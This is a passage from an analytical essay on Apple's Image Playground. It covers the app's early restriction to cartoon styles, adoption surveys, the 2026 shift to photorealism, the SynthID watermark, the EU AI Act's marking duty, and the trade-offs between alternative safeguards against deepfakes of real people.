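Other users complained that the app got people's ages wrong. On the MacRumors forum, woolypants wrote that the Sketch and Illustration styles consistently gave a middle-aged couple grey hair, lined faces and tired eyes. Another user replied that the app had made a middle-aged sibling look like a child, their father look older and their mother look younger. Such errors would probably spoil a picture meant for a birthday card. But these are anecdotes, and the errors go in both directions, so the app may simply have been bad at judging age.

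One App Store reviewer found that the Illustration style gave a better likeness than Animation but was "incredibly unflattering", and that both styles exaggerated people's features. Caricaturists do this on purpose, to people who have agreed to it or are famous enough to expect it, but someone who asked for a pleasant picture of a sister may not want her features exaggerated.

### How many people used the app

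Surveys of Apple Intelligence have produced very different results. In April 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley reported that nearly 80% of eligible iPhone users in the United States had used it in the previous six months, according to GuruFocus' *Apple Intelligence Gains Momentum as Users Show Willingness to Pay*. In a reader poll for TechRadar's *Is Apple Intelligence already dead?*, 96% said it was not for them.

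The two surveys asked different people different questions. Someone who tried a feature once would count as a user for Morgan Stanley but might well tell TechRadar that it was not for them. Readers who dislike a product may be more eager to vote in a poll about it. Tim Cook said most people with an enabled iPhone used Apple Intelligence, but iGeeksBlog points out that Apple gave no numbers and did not define what counted as use.

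These figures cover everything from summarising email to editing photographs. The most useful source on Image Playground itself is *Do You Use It?* (2025), a June poll by TidBITS, a long-running Apple newsletter. Only 8.8% of respondents said the app had some or major impact on their everyday use of Apple devices, including 0.4% who said major. The other 91.2% reported no impact or had not used it. TidBITS warned that its readers chose whether to take part, and that they were older and more technically experienced than most Apple customers.

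Here is how the app compared with some of the other features in the poll:

| Feature | Some or major impact |
|---|---|
| Clean Up in Photos | 25.8% |
| Writing Tools | 15.8% |
| Genmoji | 9.1% |
| Image Playground | 8.8% |
| Image Wand | 1.6% |

Image Playground's low score may not be due to its lack of photographs. Clean Up, which works on real photographs, did score highest, but Genmoji, which has little need of photorealism, scored almost the same as Image Playground. Several features unrelated to pictures, such as Siri's richer language understanding, did no better. Many respondents may have been unaware of the features or had devices that could not run them.

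The newsletter's writer found Image Playground's pictures difficult to make and "entirely unsatisfying", and recommended ChatGPT to anyone who wanted AI graphics, partly because it let users revise particular parts of a picture, which is useful even to someone who wants a cartoon.

Lomener (2026) wrote in *Enfrentamos al nuevo Image Playground de iOS 27 contra ChatGPT y Gemini* that almost nobody opened the original Image Playground app for two years. This is a journalist's impression, but it agrees with the TidBITS poll, and no published figure for the app contradicts it.

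### What users gained

Some people found the pictures useful because they were drawn. One MacRumors reader, who made newsletters for a mentoring programme, often used the app for funny caricatures of the mentors. The reader valued it as a free and private alternative to stock images, or to taking photographs from Google without permission, and hoped the pictures would appeal to the children. A photorealistic picture of a mentor in a silly situation would probably have worked less well, and might have worried a parent.

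The restriction may also have allowed users to depict people they knew. Digital Camera World's *iPhone's new Image Playground lets you make AI images of your friends* noted that many other AI image platforms had chosen not to generate real people. Apple could be more permissive about friends and relatives partly because the images would be cartoons. A cartoon of a friend is more useful on that friend's birthday card than a realistic picture of a stranger.

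Willison had expected openly artificial images to be less awkward to share, and the newsletter is a small example of people sharing them happily. But to show that the style makes the difference, researchers would have to survey senders and recipients about both openly artificial and realistic images.

The app's suggestions and presets also meant that it took little skill to use, though a photographic preset would have been just as easy. A post in Apple's education community recommended it to teachers and students for making classroom images quickly. Toback complained that it was like a children's game, but that could appeal to a teacher of eight-year-olds.

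Much of the convenience of Apple's image generator came from its placement in Apple's own apps. Counterpoint Research praised its close integration with Messages, Notes and Keynote, which let users add a picture without switching apps. To send one through WhatsApp, they had to save it and then attach it.

Speed and privacy are more closely connected to the restriction. The early model ran on the device, so a photograph of a user's child did not have to leave the phone. A small model may be able to make a good enough cartoon even if it can't make a convincing photograph, because viewers don't expect realistic skin or shadows in a cartoon. If so, the drawn styles helped make private, unlimited generation possible.

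Apple gave up part of this gain in 2026. According to the App Store page, the app's models now run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, and Apple promises that photos are "never stored or shared, even with Apple". Users therefore have to trust Apple to protect the data they send. Apple also plans to limit use of server-based features, including Image Playground, and to make anyone who reaches the limit wait before using them again.

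### Before and after iOS 27

Apple (2026) announced an "all-new Image Playground that creates photorealistic imagery", which let reviewers compare a restricted version with an unrestricted one. Most preferred the new version, though not all of them liked it.

In *Shocker! Image Playground in iOS 27 is actually useful*, Hardy (2026) gave three prompts to both the old version of Image Playground and the first test version of the new one. He works for the website Cult of Mac, where staff say that whoever runs the home page "has the football". He used the app to announce when the job changed hands.

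| Prompt | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| An American football with French fries | Laces in the wrong place or shape | Correct football, appetising fries |
| A dragon holding a football | Five limbs and a barely recognisable ball | A good dragon and a correct ball |
| A potato chip playing video games at a party | Three legs and poor game controllers | A picture he would put in an invitation |

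His colleague D. Griffin Jones was less impressed and thought the new version was about two years behind its rivals. The app filled a newspaper page with gibberish and, when asked for a surrealist painting of computers at a party, drew nearly identical computers. Cattafesta (2026), in *Aperçu d'Image Playground sur iOS 27*, called the new app more ambitious than the old one but still not convincing.

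The finished version has also had a mixed reception. In November, AppleInsider's *Image Playground is finally decent, and it's about time* (2026) judged the app worth using at last, crediting better image generation and the ability to edit photos by describing the change. An App Store reviewer found that a photorealistic dog on a bench might come out well, but the quality could get much worse if the dog also had to play a banjo. The same reviewer complained that the app often ignored requested changes and returned almost the same picture.

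The better reviews may not be due to the lifting of the style restriction, because Apple changed several other things in the same release. It replaced the model, moved generation to servers and added editing tools. Users could also choose the shape of an image and turn one into a Lock Screen wallpaper (MacRumors, 2026). The filter may have changed as well. Christoffel found "far fewer restrictions than before" (*iOS 27 adds custom wallpaper creation through revamped Image Playground app*), though he may have meant the limits on style.

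Hardy's examples mostly show the effect of a better model. None of his three prompts asked for a photograph, and the old pictures failed because of badly drawn laces and extra legs. An illustrator could draw the football correctly in any of Apple's three styles. The appetising fries may be an exception, since drawn food rarely makes people hungry.

The update to iOS 26 is more informative because Apple improved its own model that year but kept the same three styles. MacRumors compared portraits from the two versions and found softer, more varied hair in the Animation style, a closer likeness in a Sketch portrait of a colleague, and better colours and backgrounds in Illustration. Apple could therefore fix some of the worst faults without allowing photorealism.

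However, one reader replied that most people had little use for cartoonish images, and that no improvement to the algorithm would change that. This loss does come from the restriction. Comparing iOS 18 with iOS 26 can't measure it, because both versions of Apple's model had the same restriction, and the comparison with iOS 27 mixes its effect with those of everything else Apple changed.

A fairer test is now possible, because the new app still offers Animation, Illustration and Sketch as presets. Researchers could ask one group to use only those three for a month and let another group use any style, with the same model and filter for both. They could compare how many pictures each group sent to friends or put in a document, and how often people gave up and opened another app.

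## Narrower safeguards and Apple's change of course in 2026

Apple gave up its restriction to drawn styles in two steps. In 2025 it let Image Playground users send requests for other styles to ChatGPT, while its own model still made only drawings. In 2026 it introduced a model of its own that also makes photorealistic pictures, and promised to put an invisible watermark in every image.

### ChatGPT's styles in 2025

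Apple (2025) announced the first step on 9 June 2025. Animation, Illustration and Sketch remained available and still worked offline. AppleInsider (2025) found five other styles, none of them photographic, that depended on OpenAI's model: anime, oil painting, print, vector and watercolour. The larger change was an option called "Any Style", which let users describe the look they wanted. AppleInsider suggested using it for a baby-shower poster with a realistic stork, and noted that users could also ask for a particular artist's style.

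For any of these styles, the app sent the user's description or photo to ChatGPT. Apple promised to share nothing without the user's permission, and the app showed a warning first. This protected the user's privacy, but the app didn't need permission from a friend whose photo the user sent. Someone who wanted a humiliating picture of a colleague could accept the warning and send the colleague's photo.

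ChatGPT's limit on free accounts would have slowed down anyone who wanted dozens of fakes, but it did little to stop someone from making one.

### Apple's own photorealistic model

On 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) announced that Image Playground would make images in "virtually any style, now including photorealistic". The new model runs on Apple's servers and belongs to a family that Apple built with Google. Apple limited daily image generation, citing the demands of large server models, and offered higher limits with most paid iCloud+ plans.

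Apple's user guide, *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac*, now lists "Any Style" among Apple's own styles, with ChatGPT as a separate choice. Apple's model therefore now handles "Any Style" requests, which the company had left to OpenAI a year earlier.

TechRadar's *Congratulations, Apple Intelligence can now effectively generate fake images* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the app made a flyer for a bake sale. Given a photo of a man called Phil and a request to show him piping a cake next to a bowl of fruit, the app produced a photorealistic image. Further requests changed the berries in the bowl to blueberries and added a tower of cupcakes. The reporter had no idea whether Phil had ever baked anything. In 2024 Craig Federighi had not wanted anyone to wonder whether Joanna Stern had really worn a fuzzy hat, but people who saw this flyer might not think to question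 whether Phil had really decorated the cake.

Apple's keynote included a similar picture of a woman holding a birthday cake. Weatherbed (2026) noticed in *Apple is embracing the fantasy of AI photo editing* that the app had also changed her clothes and the background, although the request mentioned only the cake. A user who doesn't mean to mislead anyone can therefore end up with a realistic picture that is false in ways they did not choose.

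The new app came out with iOS 27 in September 2026, but without the watermark Apple had promised. In *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*, Chawake (2026) reports that the watermark arrived with iOS 27.2. In *iOS 27.2 just upgraded Apple Photos in two ways, here’s what’s new*, Christoffel (2026) dates that update to the last week of October. So for several weeks, the photorealistic pictures iPhone owners could make of people they knew lacked this watermark.

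In June, Apple's camera executives said that edited photos already carried metadata about the use of AI and would get the watermark later in the year, according to MacStories' *Three Features Coming to Photos This Fall via Apple Intelligence*. Image Playground's pictures also had a metadata label, but Weatherbed knew of no other major platform that used Apple's format, and screenshots don't preserve metadata. The October update presumably did not affect pictures that people had already shared.

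### Possible reasons for the change

Apple does not seem to have explained why it accepted photorealism in 2026 after ruling it out in 2024 over worries about deepfakes. Its June announcement does not mention those worries. PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026) quotes Leslie Ikemoto, a director at Apple, calling the new version "a major upgrade for image generation", but she did not say why realistic pictures had become acceptable.

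In an interview for *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, Jon McCormack, who runs the iPhone's camera software, said, "A photograph is of something that actually happened." He described limits that Apple had put on editing in the Photos app, but he was not talking about Image Playground.

Weatherbed suspected that the watermark was the reason. OpenAI had recently adopted the same system, and some online platforms were starting to label marked images automatically, so Apple might have expected fewer people to be misled. The release dates are evidence against this, because Apple could have held back photorealism until October if it had considered the watermark essential. Apple may still have counted on the watermark in the long run and accepted a gap of a few weeks.

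iDrop News' *Image Playground Grows Up with Photorealistic AI in iOS 27* thought that Apple's models probably weren't ready for photorealism in 2024, as Stephen Hackett had suspected at the time. If so, Apple gave up little by restricting the app to drawings, and its decision is weak evidence of how much weight it put on deepfakes. Its worry could still have been sincere.

Commercial pressure is another possibility. Jared White, a critic of generative AI, wrote in *Apple Has Officially Stopped Caring About Purveying Accurate Information* (2026) that the only change he could see since 2024 was the business press's steady complaint that Apple was behind. AppleInsider's *Image Playground gets realistic AI image generation in iOS 27* (2026) also described the new model as closing a gap with OpenAI and Google, but did not object to it. Neither source had evidence from inside Apple.

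The change may also have been less of a reversal than it looked. In 2024 John Giannandrea warned about deepfakes, but he also said there was "no reason to do that in the first version", according to The Decoder. His remark is consistent with Apple having planned all along to loosen the limits in a second version.

### How SynthID works

SynthID, the watermark Apple chose, comes from Google DeepMind. Unlike metadata, it is part of the image itself. Google DeepMind trained two neural networks together, one to add the mark and one to find it. The first changes pixel values by amounts too small to see:

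marked image = original image + faint pattern

The second network examines a picture and estimates how likely it is to contain such a pattern. Developers of such watermarks usually crop, shrink and compress the marked images during training, so that the two networks learn patterns that survive ordinary handling. They also have to choose how confident the detector must be before it reports a mark. With a low threshold, the detector finds more marks that editing has weakened but also flags more pictures that never had one.

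An edit must change enough pixels to hold the watermark. When Google began watermarking pictures edited in Google Photos, it warned that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, might be too small to label (Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025)).

Apple watermarks drawings as well as realistic pictures. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *肉眼不可见：苹果iOS 27.2新增隐形水印，AI生图/修图均有迹可查* (2026), the watermark covers Image Playground, Image Wand and three editing tools in the Photos app: Clean Up, Extend (which adds space around a picture) and Spatial Reframing (which shifts the angle of view).

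### A visible style and an invisible watermark

| | Drawn style | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Who can notice it | Anyone who sees the picture | Only someone who checks, or a platform that checks for them |
| Tool needed | None | A detector, such as the one at synthid.com |
| After copying and editing | Stays visible in screenshots and crops | Should survive cropping, but can fail |
| For someone shown without consent | Prevents a realistic fake, but not a cruel drawing | Can help prove afterwards that a realistic picture is fake |

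Needing a separate tool to read the mark is a serious weakness in everyday use. The iPhone has no built-in way to read it, as WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) points out. Someone who receives a suspicious picture in a group chat has to save it and upload it to a website, or ask Google's Gemini about it. People do that when they already doubt a picture, and a convincing fake raises few doubts. Automatic labels on social networks would help more, but they would not cover most private messages.

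How often the mark survives is also uncertain. WinFuture reports that it should withstand cropping, but Apple's announcement gives no detection rate. According to the article on McCormack, researchers have shown that digital watermarks can fail.

Even a reliable detector would miss many AI images, because not every generator adds the mark. In a hypothetical case, an insurer receives 1,000 disputed photographs, and half are AI-made. Half of those fakes come from generators that use SynthID, and the detector finds the mark in 90% of them, or 225 pictures. The remaining 775 pictures would still include 275 fakes, so a picture with no detected mark would have about a 35% chance of being AI-made, compared with 50% before the check. The check would therefore be much more useful for exposing fakes than for confirming that photographs are real.

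A positive result can also mislead. IT之家 stresses that a photograph someone really took gets the watermark if its owner uses one of the editing tools that add it. If a driver photographs a dented door after a collision and then removes a rubbish bin from the background, the picture is still a true record of the dent, but it carries the same kind of mark as a picture of Phil's imaginary bakery. The other driver could point to the mark and call the dent a fake.

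Apple has introduced a separate feature on the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple Reference Image, for proving that a photograph is real. The main camera securely marks the data as it takes the picture. Apple's servers then turn that data into an image that nobody can alter, and the Photos app keeps it for comparison, according to IT之家. The driver could show the reference image with the bin still in it. This helps only people who own a new, expensive phone and thought of the problem in advance.

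The watermark might help a person shown without consent convince others, such as an employer, that a compromising picture is false, but it offers them little else. It does not stop anyone from making or sharing the picture, and Apple describes it as a way to identify AI-generated images, not the people who made them. Labels did not make pornographic deepfakes seem less wrongful to Kugler and Pace's participants, and a hidden mark is unlikely to do better than a label everyone can read.

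### The European duty to mark AI images

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as AI-generated. The methods must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The requirement covers drawn images as well as realistic ones, so a company cannot avoid it by restricting styles.

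The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Brightening a photograph would presumably qualify, but generating a boy's missing leg, as Apple's Clean Up can now do, is harder to describe as standard editing.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for generators already on the market by the August date. Apple released its photorealistic model after that date, but did not cite the Act in its announcement as a reason for the watermark.

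The separate duty to disclose deep fakes applies to people and organisations that use AI professionally. Someone who makes a realistic picture of a neighbour for private purposes has no such duty, so the hidden mark may be the only sign of AI that the law requires in that picture.

### Limiting realism only for real people

A company could also allow photorealism except for people whom viewers can identify. If Apple limited its 2024 restriction to likenesses in this way, Phil's friend would still get a realistic cake from Image Playground, but Phil would appear as a cartoon or not at all.

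The rule targets realistic fakes of real people, including sexual ones. Users could still picture an oak worktop beside green tiles, or make a realistic image of a person who does not exist. The rule would not prevent fake images of a cracked phone screen or an explosion. Users could no longer make realistic pictures of themselves and their families, which Apple has made one of the main attractions of the new app.

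Apple would be well placed to enforce such a rule because users usually depict someone by choosing a photograph, so the app can detect when a request involves a real face. Typed requests are harder to control because a description may identify a famous person without naming them, as He and colleagues found with film and game characters.

A narrower version of the restriction would apply only to pictures of children. It would protect those whom sexual fakes harm most and still let adults make realistic pictures of one another, but it would do little about the abuse of adults. Even a perfect rule for minors would have prevented less than 1% of the sexualised Grok images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found in its sample.

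The software would also have to estimate ages, and it would sometimes mistake a young-looking adult for a child. It would probably also flag some pictures with no photorealistic person in them, as OpenAI's classifier did. Refusing every flagged request would annoy a lot of people. Switching to a drawn style instead would make these mistakes less serious, because a user who asked for a realistic bowl of fruit would get a cartoon and could try again. The app would still have to refuse sexual requests, whatever the style.

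X restricted Grok by both person and subject, blocking images of real people in revealing clothes while still allowing ordinary realistic portraits. Pictures of people in minimal clothing then became much rarer on X, although the paywall it had introduced days earlier probably contributed to the drop.

### Asking the person in the picture

White thought Apple should either not make such images of people or use face detection to require a verified opt-in from everyone shown. Under a system like this, Phil might get a message on his own phone, confirm his identity with his face, and approve the bakery picture before his friend could make it.

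A consent check is meant to stop people from using someone's likeness against their will, whether or not the result looks real. It could therefore stop a cruel cartoon of a classmate, which neither a style restriction nor a watermark does. Users can still make any picture, including a realistic one, if the people shown in it agree.

Requiring permission from the people pictured would be awkward in practice. A birthday card would no longer be a surprise, and nobody could approve a picture of a dead grandfather. Parents would have to answer for young children. Phil might agree to a flyer without agreeing to whatever else his friend thinks of, so the app would have to ask about each picture or each kind of picture. A company would need some way to match faces with the people who had given permission, which brings its own privacy risks.

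Meta has taken the opposite approach. In July 2026 it began letting people use other users' public Instagram posts to generate AI images unless the account owner switched the setting off, according to MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App*. Meta therefore treats users who have never heard of the setting as willing.

On Apple's developer forum, a user called jouzas asked for something much milder, writing that Apple could at least show warnings about the ethics of making such pictures (jouzas, in *Generating Images of Real People Without Their Consent*). A warning would barely inconvenience users. It might stop someone who had not thought about the other person's feelings, but not someone who meant to hurt them.

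### Limits on edits and checks on finished pictures

Apple limits how much an edit in the Photos app can change. McCormack's interviewer reports that Clean Up will not remove the main subject of a picture, that the app will not alter the main subject's face, and that Extend works only once and enlarges the picture by 25%. These limits are meant to keep an edited photograph close to what happened. They let users straighten a horizon or remove a passer-by, and the software does not have to identify anyone in the picture.

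Apple's editing tools can still add false details to photos. When TechRadar's reporter used Clean Up to remove a large toy bear from a photograph, it generated a made-up leg and sock in place of the ones the bear had hidden. In September, Spatial Reframing put an unknown man into a Reddit user's photo, according to TechRadar's *iOS 27's Spatial Reframing tool hallucinates a complete stranger in photo*. Someone who finds the limits on these tools too strict can also open Image Playground on the same phone and ask for a new scene.

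Output filters block subjects such as sex, gore and hateful symbols, and let users choose any style for everything else. Apple says it trains its models to respect a list of sensitive subjects, runs separate safety models for different languages, and has native speakers try to provoke bad results. Unlike OpenAI, Apple has not said how often forbidden pictures get through.

These filters have to catch more when a generator can make photorealistic images. A realistic picture of a burning school might frighten parents in a way that a cartoon would not, but a filter that blocked every burning building would also stop a teacher making a poster about fire safety.

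### Critics, reviewers and the first three months

Much of the criticism in June 2026 concerned people who could be depicted without ever using the app. White called it "a wild breach of morality" to give every user a deepfake generator. He accepted that people had manipulated photographs long before AI and that some of Apple's editing tools were useful, but he saw no legitimate demand for made-up pictures of friends and relatives. On the forum, jouzas worried that anyone who found a photo online could make a realistic picture of its subject doing anything and share it with anyone.

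Other critics were more concerned about photography. Weatherbed wrote that Apple no longer seemed to believe photos should capture reality accurately. Amateur Photographer's *In my opinion Apple is about to take a very dangerous step* complained that Apple was steadily embracing AI imagery despite claiming to be different from its rivals.

Reviewers who tried the app mostly saw the change as an overdue repair. Hardy found the app "actually useful" in June, and AppleInsider called it "a practical creative tool" in November. They were judging its value to users, while White and jouzas were concerned about the people depicted, so both groups can be right. The three prompts that impressed Hardy involved a football, a dragon and a potato chip, but no real people. A rule against photorealistic images of identifiable people would have allowed all three and removed much of White's objection.

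As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published reports of anyone using the new Image Playground to deceive or abuse someone. This is mildly reassuring, since journalists found offensive pictures from Meta's and Google's apps within days. But misuse of Image Playground may be harder to detect, because its pictures mostly go into private messages, whereas Grok posted its pictures in public, where researchers could count them. A victim might not know which app had made a picture, and few people would think to check it for a watermark.
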